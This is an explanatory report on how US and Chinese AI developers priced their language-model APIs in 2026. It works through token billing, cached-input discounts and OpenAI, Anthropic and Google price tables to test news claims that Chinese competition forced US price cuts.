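# US AI price cuts and Chinese competition in 2026

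## How AI models are priced, and what was reported in August 2026

Between July and September 2026, several US AI developers, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, lowered the prices of some models or dropped plans to raise them. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) had released models that were close to the American ones in ability and cost less to use. In *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, published on 30 August in The Business Times, a Singapore financial daily, Liu (2026) attributed the US price cuts to this Chinese competition. Judging that claim requires knowing how developers charge for a model, because "the price" can mean several different sums that do not always change together.

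### Tokens and the bill

The products are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to read a request and write a reply. They process text in small pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character, according to *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Fortune (2024) put 1,000 of ChatGPT's tokens at about 750 English words, so a million tokens would be about 750,000 words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. The number of words per token varies by language and developer.

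Customers pay for AI models through a subscription or an API (application programming interface). A subscription is a fixed monthly fee for a chatbot or coding tool, usually with some limit on use. ChatGPT Plus, for example, cost $20 a month when Fortune reported on it. With an API, the customer's own software sends requests to a model, and the provider charges for every token. Most of the news in the summer of 2026 concerned API prices.

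Developers publish a list price for API use in US dollars per million tokens. They set one rate for input, the text the customer sends, and a higher one for output, the text the model writes. Output costs more because a model can process a whole input at once but has to produce its reply one token after another. A list price of $2/$10 means $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. Sometimes a developer offers a promotional price, which is a list price announced with an end date.

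There is usually a third rate. Customers often send the same text again and again: a long set of instructions, a contract, the earlier part of a conversation. The provider can store the text in processed form and reuse it, and it then bills those tokens as cached input, at a discount. When Tencent Cloud halved its prices for a Chinese model, MiniMax-M3, in June 2026, the Global Times listed three fees: input, output and "cache hit". The bill is the sum of the three:

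*cost = (input tokens × input price) + (cached tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)*

A hypothetical model costs $2 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. In one day, a firm sends it 1 million new tokens and 5 million cached ones, and gets half a million back. The firm owes $2 for the new input, $1 for the cached input and $5 for the output, or $8 in all. Without the discount for cached input, it would owe $17.

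Dividing the $8 by the 6.5 million tokens gives an effective price of about $1.23 per million tokens, which is not any model's list price. The effective price is total spending divided by total tokens. It falls when a developer cuts its prices, but also when customers move some of their work to a cheaper model, even if list prices don't change.

### Tiers and open weights

Developers generally sell a range of models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three versions, the flagship Sol, the mid-tier Terra and the low-cost Luna. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Value-for-Money AI Reshapes Competitive Landscape* described Sol and Terra as meant for complex work and Luna, the lightest and cheapest, for simple jobs. The range is useful because most office work does not need the flagship. Businesses can use a cheaper model for routine coding, summaries and customer service and keep the expensive one for their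 hardest problems, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) explained. A price cut may apply to only some tiers. When OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra, it left the price of its flagship unchanged, according to 凤凰网's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026), an item on the Chinese news portal Phoenix.

Many of the Chinese models are also open-weight, which affects what people pay to use them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, or parameters, the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model. Anybody with suitable hardware can then download the model, adapt it and run it, or sell access to it in competition with the developer. The developer's list price is therefore only one of several prices for using the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control. Song De, who owns an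 AI-themed bar in Beijing, runs DeepSeek's V4 Flash on two workstations at the bar and gives his customers free tokens, according to an AFP story published by B360, *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026). He pays DeepSeek nothing but still has to pay for the machines and electricity.

### Why bills can rise while prices fall

One reason recent models use more tokens per job is that they reason at length. Before answering a hard question, a model may write pages of working, which the provider bills as output tokens, the most expensive kind, even if the customer sees only the answer.

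The other is work as an agent, in which a model carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running a program and reading the result to decide what to do next. Each step is normally a new request that includes the record of all the earlier ones. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the record is 40,000 tokens long after twenty steps, but the twenty requests add up to 420,000 input tokens. Of those, 380,000 are repeats, so the cached price matters a good deal to anyone who runs agents.

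Suppose the invented model's developer halves all three rates, but the firm starts using agents and now uses three times as many tokens of each kind. Its bill rises from $8 to $12. In practice, the increase in token use depends heavily on the task. Open Forum's *Will Chinese models win the AI price war?* put the cost of agents at "several orders of magnitude" above that of ordinary language models, which would mean a hundredfold or more, but this is a commentator's round figure and should carry little weight. Asia Business Daily reported that paying users of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, objected to the number of tokens it consumed. In June, OODA Loop's *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* described large companies and startups as frustrated with their AI costs and turning to tools that switch between models to save money.

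OpenAI and Anthropic had moved some business customers from fixed subscriptions to payment by use, according to 华侨网's *中国AI把价格打下来，美国巨头一口气降80%* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Financial Times report. Some of these customers felt the cost of their growing token use all at once, because the fixed fee had hidden it, and then restricted their employees' use of AI or tried other models.

Cost per task is therefore often the useful number for a buyer. It is the average bill for completing one test task, so it reflects both the list price and the number of tokens the model uses. A model with a low list price can lose much of its advantage if it uses many tokens.

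### The Business Times report

Liu's article is a news feature about how people in China and the United States use each other's models, and it mixes quite different kinds of statements. A Chinese version, *中国缩小与美国前沿差距引恐慌* (2026), had appeared two weeks earlier, on 16 August, in 联合早报, Singapore's main Chinese-language daily. It opened with the same two users, and its headline described the Silicon Valley price cuts as rare.

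According to the photograph's caption, OpenAI was going to cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%, and Anthropic had dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5, a Claude model below its flagship. Anyone can check these changes against the companies' price lists. The caption was out of date, since OpenAI had cut Luna's price a month before. Anthropic's decision left the price of Sonnet 5 unchanged.

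Liu mainly compares Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, at $4.40 per million output tokens, with Claude Sonnet 5, at $10. That makes the Chinese model 56% cheaper, but only on list prices and only for output. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Model GLM-5.2 Poses Challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) gave the model's list price as $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output. It also mentioned a "trade-off in output token usage", which apparently means that GLM-5.2 writes more tokens than its peers for the same work. ChinaTechNews still considered the saving substantial, but output would cost the same on both models if GLM-5.2 wrote about 2.3 times as many tokens as Sonnet 5. The result also depends on which American model is chosen, since Luna's output price after the cut was $1.20, well below GLM-5.2's. Neither comparison shows which country's models are cheaper for a given job.

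Liu also gives usage figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many competing models. Chinese models led there in tokens used, but users spent more on American models.

The two users' accounts are anecdotal. Li Jianian, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, installed GLM-5.2 on a local server and gave it some of the tasks for which he had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. He estimates that the Chinese model is as good for around 70% of his day-to-day work. This fits the headline well enough, as one customer's experience of a cheaper substitute. The experience of Cheng Xiao (a pseudonym), a video creator in Chengdu, fits it badly, because he goes to some trouble to buy American models even though Chinese ones are easily available to him. He finds Claude "smarter" at complex coding. Anthropic does not offer its services in China, so he reaches Claude through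 a virtual private network and pays an intermediary to top up his account. When he lost his latest account, he switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Liu said that GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max approach Claude's performance on multiple tasks, which is a judgement about test results. The word "forcing" in the headline is an inference about the cause, since a price list shows only what changed and on which day.

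Other news organisations had drawn much the same inference earlier in the month. On 1 August Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* announced a "full-scale price war" as Chinese models such as Kimi K3 competed for the American market, and named Anthropic as the clearest holdout. On 10 August AFP reported more cautiously that the leading US companies were under pressure to lower prices. The technology analyst Jack Gold told the agency that he hesitated to call it a price war, and he pointed to two further sources of pressure: OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to show a profit, and corporate customers were balking at the cost of agents. The Financial Times followed on 14 August with a report that also appeared as Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). That version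 described the US companies as fighting to keep cost-conscious customers who were leaving for Chinese rivals, and it included Anthropic in the price war, two weeks after Axios had called the company a holdout.

The reports from these four news organisations, including The Business Times, are far from four independent pieces of evidence, because they all cite the same 80% cut in Luna's price. Two also cite Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, which was then Anthropic's most capable model.

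### Three questions in one headline

The headline of 30 August contains three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Whether US prices fell depends on the model tier and on whether one measures the price per token or the price of a given level of ability. The 80% cut to an existing model was clearly a fall. Opus 5 is harder to classify. It cost half as much as Fable 5, but its output price of $25 was the same as that of Opus 4.8, the model it replaced, so customers got a better model for the same price. One planned price increase was cancelled, and the price of one flagship model did not change.

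In August, it was less clear than the coverage suggested that Chinese models were still cheaper. 凤凰网 pointed out that Terra's list price after its cut was $2/$12, below Kimi K3's $3/$15. AFP reported that DeepSeek had told programmers to expect a "significant increase" in its prices. List prices alone also don't show which models are cheaper, for the reasons that apply to GLM-5.2 and Sonnet 5.

Even if US prices fell and Chinese models were cheaper throughout, something other than Chinese competition could have caused the cuts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported on 11 June, about five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, that OpenAI was considering cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them. In mid-July, Chang's *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (2026) named both Claude's gains and cheap Chinese alternatives as OpenAI's reasons.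 Analysts whom the Global Times consulted in June credited both cheaper technology and competition. Chinese competition could still have influenced OpenAI's thinking in June, since DeepSeek had already cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in late May.

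## OpenAI's published prices

Until April 2026, OpenAI's main model was GPT-5.4, priced at $2.50/$15. Its successor, GPT-5.5, cost twice as much, at $5/$30. By late September, OpenAI was selling a better model than either for $2/$10. Most of the drop from GPT-5.5's price therefore reversed an increase made only a few months earlier.

Headlines about OpenAI in those months described three different things as price cuts. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* covered models already on sale, whose users paid less from that day without changing anything. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) covered a temporary discount, which helped existing users in the same way, but firms could not build it into the next year's budget. Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (2026) covered new models that cost less than their predecessors.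 When a developer releases a cheaper successor, the old model usually keeps its price, so customers save only if they switch, and they first have to check that the new model does their work equally well.

The table lists OpenAI's changes in order. Prices are for standard speed and prompts of ordinary length. A dash means the model had no direct predecessor.

| Date (2026) | Model | Old price | New price | Change, input / output | Cached input | Promotional? |
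|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5, successor to GPT-5.4 | $2.50/$15 | $5/$30 | +100% / +100% | $0.25 → $0.50 | No |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol, successor to GPT-5.5 | $5/$30 | $5/$30 | none | $0.50, unchanged | No |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Terra, new tier | – | $2.50/$15 | – | $0.25 | No |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna, new tier | – | $1/$6 | – | $0.10 | No |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, same model | $1/$6 | $0.20/$1.20 | −80% / −80% | $0.10 → $0.02 | No |
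| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra, same model | $2.50/$15 | $2/$12 | −20% / −20% | $0.25 → $0.20 | No |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, same model | $5/$30 | $4/$20 | −20% / −33% | $0.50 → $0.40 | Yes |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, new tier | – | $10/$50 | – | $1 | No |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, successor to GPT-5.6 Sol | $4/$20 | $2/$10 | −50% / −50% | $0.40 → $0.20 | No |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna, successor to GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20/$1.20 | $0.10/$0.50 | −50% / −58% | $0.02 → $0.01 | No |
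| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol, successor to GPT-6 Sol | $2/$10 | $2/$10 | none | $0.20 → $0.10 | No |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra, successor to GPT-5.6 Terra | $2/$12 | $1/$5 | −50% / −58% | $0.20 → $0.05 | No |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, successor to GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | $8/$40 | −20% / −20% | $1 → $0.40 | No |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol, successor to GPT-6.1 Sol | $2/$10 | $2/$10 | none | $0.10, unchanged | No |

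### The increase in April

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 as a more expensive model alongside GPT-5.4, as gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pricing Doubles to $5/$30 per 1M Tokens* reported at the time. Customers who stayed with GPT-5.4 still paid $2.50/$15 per million tokens. But if a cheaper successor counts as a price cut, a more expensive one must count as a price increase.

By that measure, OpenAI's prices had been rising for several models in a row. OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed the older models for sale on 21 September. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cost $1.25/$10, and GPT-5.2 cost $1.75/$14. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came next, at the prices shown in the table. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the input price quadrupled and the output price tripled.

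OpenAI's own pages contradict reports on some marketing websites that it cut the price of GPT-5.5 in May. In late June, the company described a model priced at $2.50/$15 as half the price of GPT-5.5, which puts GPT-5.5 at $5/$30. It was charging the same price in September.

### The launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced the three GPT-5.6 models on 26 June and at first offered them only to a small group of partners. Sol, the flagship, cost the same as GPT-5.5. Terra cost the same as GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) rated Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5. If that rating is fair, the April increase had already disappeared for anyone who needed no more than GPT-5.5's ability, five weeks before the first announced price cut.

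Luna, the least expensive of the new models at $1/$6, cost more than the GPT-5.4 generation's "mini" at $0.75/$4.50 and "nano" at $0.20/$1.25.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI also began charging 1.25 times the normal input price to store text in its cache, though it kept its 90% discount on reading cached input. Suppose a law firm sends Sol a 100,000-token contract and asks ten questions about it, one after another. Storing the contract costs about $0.63 and rereading it nine times costs $0.45, so the contract adds roughly $1.08 to the bill. It would have added $0.95 under the rules for GPT-5.5, which had no storage charge, and $5 without caching. The new charge is small compared with the saving from caching, but it is an increase that the $5/$30 list price does not reflect.

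### The July and August cuts

On 30 July OpenAI lowered the prices of Luna and Terra and left Sol's unchanged. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to more efficient models and servers. The cuts applied to existing models and had no end date.

The cuts came unusually soon. Axios noted that such cuts often follow months after a launch, but OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.6 only three weeks before. (Axios was evidently counting from the general release, since the limited preview had begun almost five weeks earlier.) The much-cited 80% cut in Luna's price is therefore measured from a price that had been available to most customers for about three weeks. Luna's new price of $0.20/$1.20 was barely below GPT-5.4 nano's $0.20/$1.25, so customers got a more capable model for about the same price. OpenAI said Luna was on par with the best models of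 a year before.

On 21 August, VeitB (2026), in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol*, announced on OpenAI's developer forum that the company was lowering Sol's price "by over 20% for the next 3 months". The input price fell by 20% and the output price by a third, so a customer's saving depended on the mix of input and output. The firm in the earlier example, which uses 1 million new input tokens, 5 million cached ones and half a million output tokens a day, would have paid $22.50 a day for Sol before the change and $16 after it, a saving of 29%. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) announced the same price on the same day for customers who buy the model through Amazon's cloud service.

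Even with the discount, Sol cost more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists Sol at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $15 for GPT-5.4. The two are comparable because OpenAI places Sol at roughly the level in its range that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had occupied. The output price at that level rose by $15 in April and fell by $10 in August, while the input price rose by $2.50 and then fell by $1.

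If a prompt exceeded 272,000 tokens, as a large archive of documents might, OpenAI doubled the input price and raised the output price by 50% for the whole request. Even with the discount, Sol then cost $8 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

### Paying for speed

These prices are all for standard speed. On 30 July OpenAI also introduced Fast mode, which ran Sol up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price and replaced an older service called Priority Processing. Fast mode for Sol cost $10/$60 at first and $8/$40 after the August discount. Both prices were lower than the $12.50/$75 OpenAI charged for GPT-5.5 at the faster speed, which was two and a half times its standard rate.

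OpenAI charged half the standard price for non-urgent work sent through its Batch service, so Sol cost $2/$10 there in late August. A month later, GPT-6 Sol cost the same at standard speed.

By November, OpenAI was selling a third speed, Ultrafast, for the two GPT-6.2 models. *Flagship models*, OpenAI's price list as of 21 November, lists Ultrafast at three times the standard price until 28 February 2027 and six times from 1 March. For GPT-6.2 Astra, this means $24/$120 rising to $48/$240. The lower price is effectively promotional, though OpenAI doesn't call it that.

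For models released since 5 March 2026, OpenAI charges 10% more when customers need their data processed in a particular region.

### A dearer flagship and cheaper successors

OpenAI launched its new flagship, GPT‑6 Astra, on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, at $10/$50 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). That was two and a half times the price of Sol, which OpenAI had discounted thirteen days earlier. Compared with Sol's price before the discount, Astra cost twice as much per token for input and two thirds more for output. OpenAI justified the price by cost per task, arguing in its own *GPT‑6 Astra* that the model finishes jobs with fewer tokens and fewer retries. List prices can neither confirm nor refute that claim. Astra was still far from the most expensive model on OpenAI's price list, which also included "pro" versions of some models, such as GPT-5.5 pro at $30/$180.

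The cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol at $2/$10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10/$0.50, followed on 22 September. An OpenAI spokesperson told Franzen that these prices were permanent, not introductory. OpenAI can still change its prices, so "permanent" can only mean that it had set no end date.

Franzen calculated that GPT-6 Sol was 50% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is correct against the older model's discounted price. Against the older model's regular price of $5/$30, GPT-6 Sol was 60% cheaper for input and 67% cheaper for output. GPT-5.6 Sol had been OpenAI's flagship, while GPT-6 Sol was a mid-tier model ranked below Astra, but Franzen reported that GPT-6 Sol scored higher on benchmarks. Customers who switched got a somewhat better model for half the discounted price, a larger cut than either of the summer's changes to Sol and Terra.

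This was also when OpenAI's Sol-level prices fell below GPT-5.4's. The output price returned to GPT-5's $10, but the input price, at $2, was still above GPT-5's $1.25. GPT-6 Luna was very cheap but did not set a record low, because GPT-5 nano, which was still listed the day before, had cost $0.05 for input and $0.40 for output.

A week later OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol at the same headline price of $2/$10. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists cached input at $0.10, half the previous price and 95% below the normal input price. This cut matters most for agents. The twenty-step agent described earlier sends 420,000 input tokens, of which 380,000 are repeats. Leaving out the storage charge, its input costs about 15.6 cents on GPT-6 Sol and 11.8 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol, or 24% less. By November, customers could also store text for longer at a higher price, paying 1.25 times the input rate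 for 30 minutes or 2.5 times for 12 hours.

Terra was the last of the three GPT-5.6 tiers to get a successor. Puter's *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026), a guide for software developers, dates GPT-6.1 Terra to 26 October. It cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, half as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026), the price was lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's by 50% for input, 58% for output and 75% for cached input.

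On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at $8/$40. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) described its input and output prices as 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, with 60% off cached input. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) thought the cached price was great news for long agent sessions. Four days after the launch OpenAI was still charging $10/$50 for GPT-6 Astra, so only customers who switched models got the 20% cut.

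### The end of the Sol promotion

When VeitB announced the August discount, a developer asked in the same thread what would happen to Sol's price afterwards. Another user guessed it would go back up, but added that OpenAI might have released its next model by then. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol a month into the promotion, at half the promotional price.

OpenAI had promised the discount "at least through November 21". By that day it had moved the end date to 30 November, dropped "at least", and removed GPT-5.6 Sol from its main table of flagship models. It is unclear whether OpenAI extended the discount again. If it did not, GPT-5.6 Sol went back to $5/$30 on 1 December, two and a half times the input price of GPT-6.2 Sol and three times the output price. Some firms stay on an old model for a while because switching would mean testing their software again.

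### One firm's bill from spring to autumn

The next table shows the price changes as daily bills for the same firm with the same token use, assuming the firm always moves to the newest model at each level. The bills exclude the storage charge and the "pro" models.

| What the firm uses | Before April | Late June | Late August | Late November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's most capable model | $11.25 (GPT-5.4) | $22.50 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $16.00 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $30.00 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
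| Sol or its equivalent | $11.25 (GPT-5.4) | $22.50 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $16.00 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $7.50 (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Terra | – | $11.25 (GPT-5.6) | $9.00 (GPT-5.6) | $3.75 (GPT-6.1) |
| Luna | – | $4.50 (GPT-5.6) | $0.90 (GPT-5.6) | $0.40 (GPT-6) |

In November, a firm that stayed at Sol's level paid a third less than before April and two thirds less than in June. With Luna, it paid less than a tenth of the June price. But a firm that always used OpenAI's most capable model paid nearly three times as much as before April. In early September, when that model was GPT-6 Astra, the firm would have paid $40 a day.

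The calculation assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens. OpenAI says its newer models need fewer tokens for the same work, and if so, the calculation overstates their cost relative to older ones. But for the firm's bill to fall back to $11.25, GPT-6.2 Astra would have to use only a little over a third as many tokens as GPT-5.4, in the same proportions.

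## Published prices at Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta

Google is the only one of these four companies known to have cut the price of an existing model in the summer of 2026, and the cut is due to end on 31 December. In August, Anthropic cancelled a planned price increase, and from September it released new models that cost less than the ones they replaced. Meta charged the same price for three successive versions of Muse Spark. xAI's Grok 4.7 had a lower output price than Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-6 Sol, but this does not show that xAI cut its prices.

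### Anthropic's price list

Anthropic sells its Claude models in four main tiers, which from cheapest to most expensive are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. A fifth tier, Mythos, costs the same as Fable but is open only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity.

| Date (2026) | Model | List price | Cached input | Predecessor's list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | $10/$50 | $1.00 | – (new tier) |
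| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | $2/$10 | $0.20 | $3/$15 (Sonnet 4.6) |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | $5/$25 | $0.50 | $5/$25 (Opus 4.8) |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | $10/$50 | $0.25 | $10/$50 (Fable 5) |
| September | Opus 5.5 | $4/$20 | $0.20 | $5/$25 (Opus 5) |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | $8/$40 | $0.20 | $10/$50 (Fable 5.1) |

Haiku, Anthropic's low-priced model, is missing from the table because Anthropic did not change its price. *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), the company's price list as of 31 August, lists Haiku 4.5 at $1/$5. OpenAI's Luna cost about the same until OpenAI cut its price by 80% at the end of July, which left Haiku's input price at five times Luna's.

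### The cancelled increase

Sonnet 5 went on sale on 30 June at a promotional price. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 5* recorded the original plan to charge $2/$10 through 31 August and $3/$15 after that. On 10 August Anthropic made the lower price permanent in a note added to its launch announcement, and removed the higher price from the text above the note.

Customers therefore avoided a 50% increase, but their price did not fall. The firm in the earlier examples used an invented model with the same three rates as Sonnet 5, so its bill stayed at $8 a day in September instead of rising to $12.

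Anthropic's price list excludes promotional prices and includes Sonnet 5 at $2/$10. This supports calling the price "permanent", at least in the sense that it has no end date.

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* said Anthropic had gone further than its rivals by reversing an announced price increase. That overstates Anthropic's move, since OpenAI's Luna customers were paying 80% less. PYMNTS also described Anthropic's increase as the only one scheduled among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although the same article reported that two of Google's prices would double on 1 January. Anthropic gave no reason for its decision and did not respond to a request for comment from The Stack, a technology news site.

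### More tokens for the same text

Sonnet 5's list price is a third lower than that of Sonnet 4.6, which cost $3/$15 and was still on sale at the end of August. But Sonnet 5 also has a new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Anthropic said the new tokenizer produces about 30% more tokens from the same text, as Willison (2026) reported in *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5* on the day of the launch.

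Text that came to 1 million tokens on Sonnet 4.6, and cost $3 to send, comes to about 1.3 million on Sonnet 5:

*1.3 million tokens × $2 per million = $2.60*

The saving is 13%, not 33%. Output costs fall by the same percentage if the new model's answers are as long as the old one's, so text that cost $15 to generate now costs $13.

At the $3 planned for September, the same input would have cost $3.90, or 30% more than on Sonnet 4.6. Willison called the new tokenizer "effectively a 30% price increase", which was correct at the price Anthropic then planned to charge. After the decision of 10 August, Sonnet 4.6 customers could move to the newer model and pay 13% less for the same text, instead of 30% more from September.

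The 30% is an average, and Willison's own tests showed that the increase varies widely with the kind of text. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights in English came to 2,356 tokens on Sonnet 4.6 and 3,341 on Sonnet 5, a ratio of 1.42. The ratio was 1.33 for the Spanish version, 1.27 for a long file of Python code and only 1.01 for the Chinese version. At $2 per million tokens, input therefore costs about 5% less for the English text, 15% less for the code and 33% less for the Chinese. The saving would disappear at a ratio of 1.5. This is a tiny sample, but it suggests that customers who work in English gained the least.

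Users can also choose a higher effort setting for Sonnet 5, at which it can reason for longer and use more tokens. Anthropic raised its usage limits at launch to allow for this. The extra tokens could easily cancel out a 13% saving.

### "Half the price" of Fable 5

Fable 5 launched on 9 June at $10/$50. Yellow's *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22* ranked it as the most expensive major AI model. Anthropic preferred to compare it with Mythos Preview, a restricted model that had cost more than twice as much. For most customers, who could not use Mythos Preview, Fable 5 was a new top tier at double the price of Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* put the performance gain at 5.7% on an index that combines many tests.

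Some articles misdate Fable 5's launch, perhaps because the model went on sale twice. Anthropic withdrew it in June during a dispute with the US government over access for foreign nationals, and later restored it.

On 24 July Anthropic released Opus 5, which it described as close to Fable 5 in performance at half the token price. The comparison is accurate, but The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* noted that the token rates were unchanged from Opus 4.8. Every Opus model since Opus 4.5 had the same rates.

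Anthropic made its large cut to Opus prices in November 2025, eight months before the price changes that the newspapers attributed to Chinese competition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* reported a fall from $15/$75 for Opus 4 to $5/$25 for Opus 4.5.

If Anthropic's description of Opus 5 is fair, the price of roughly Fable 5's level of ability still fell by half in a little over six weeks.

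### The 75% cut in cached input

Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the base price remained $10/$50 while the company lowered costs for some users. Anthropic's price list confirms the reported 75% cut, which lowered the price of cached input from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. Cached input for Fable 5 stayed at $1.00, so customers had to switch models to benefit.

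Park (2026), in *Three Labs Cut Frontier Prices in 72 Hours*, reports Anthropic's estimates that total bills would fall by about 25% for typical work and by up to 45% for agents that repeatedly read a long record. If nothing else changes, a 75% cut in the price of cached input saves 25% only when cached input makes up a third of the original bill, and 45% only when it makes up three fifths.

The firm in the earlier examples would save much less. Its bill would fall by 9%, from $40 on Fable 5 to $36.25 on Fable 5.1, because most of the money goes on output. The twenty-step agent described earlier would save 37% on input, which would fall from 78 cents to about 50 cents, excluding the charge for storing text. Its output would cost the same as before.

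The change also left Anthropic charging less to reread cached text with its most expensive model, Fable 5.1 ($0.25), than with the cheaper Opus 5 ($0.50). Opus 5.5 soon removed this anomaly.

### Cheaper Opus and Fable models

Opus 5.5 was on sale by 22 September at $4/$20, 20% less than Opus 5. This was the first cut in the Opus list price since November 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists cached input at $0.20, down 60%, and estimates that the model costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5.

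Lower list prices account for only part of that 40% saving. If the firm uses the same number of tokens, its daily bill falls from $20 to $15, or 25%. To save 40%, it would also have to use a fifth fewer tokens of every kind. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens per task, but customers can confirm that only by measuring token use on their own work.

Anthropic rated Opus 5.5 at the level of Fable 5.1, its best model, on most work. If that rating is right, customers could get nearly the same ability for 60% less per token. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had left Fable's base price unchanged.

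The Fable price fell on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives $8/$40, down from $10/$50 for Fable 5.1, with cached input at $0.20. All three rates fell by 20%, which cut the firm's daily bill from $36.25 to $29. A fast mode, up to two and a half times as quick, cost $16/$80. Eight days later OpenAI set the same standard price for GPT-6.2 Astra but charged $0.40 for cached input, twice Anthropic's rate.

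### Google's Flash models

Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August at a promotional price of $0.75/$3.75. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* described this as half the original price of Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had come out three weeks earlier. Several reports that summer treated the price as a cut, but Gemini 3.7 Flash had never cost more.

Gemini 3.6 Flash was the model whose price fell after launch. It launched on 21 July at $1.50/$7.50, and PYMNTS reported that Google cut it to the promotional price within weeks. The exact date is uncertain, but the new price was on Google's price list by mid-August. Existing customers then paid half as much without changing anything.

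The price history of the Flash models looks different over a longer period. The last column of the next table gives the daily bill for the same firm as before.

| Date | Model | List price | Firm's daily bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | $0.50/$3 | $2.25 |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50/$9 | $6.75 |
| 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | $1.50/$7.50 | $6.00 |
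| By mid-August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash, promotional | $0.75/$3.75 | $3.00 |
| 13 August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, promotional | $0.75/$3.75 | $3.00 |
| 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, promotional | $0.75/$3.75 | $3.00 |
| 1 January 2027 (scheduled) | Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | $1.50/$7.50 | $6.00 |

Google had tripled the price in May. According to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Flash had become Google's mid-tier model, closer to Anthropic's Sonnet than to Haiku. The newer Flash models are therefore more capable than the name suggests. Even so, a customer who moved to each new Flash model was paying a third more in the autumn than in the spring, and would pay well over twice the spring price from January.

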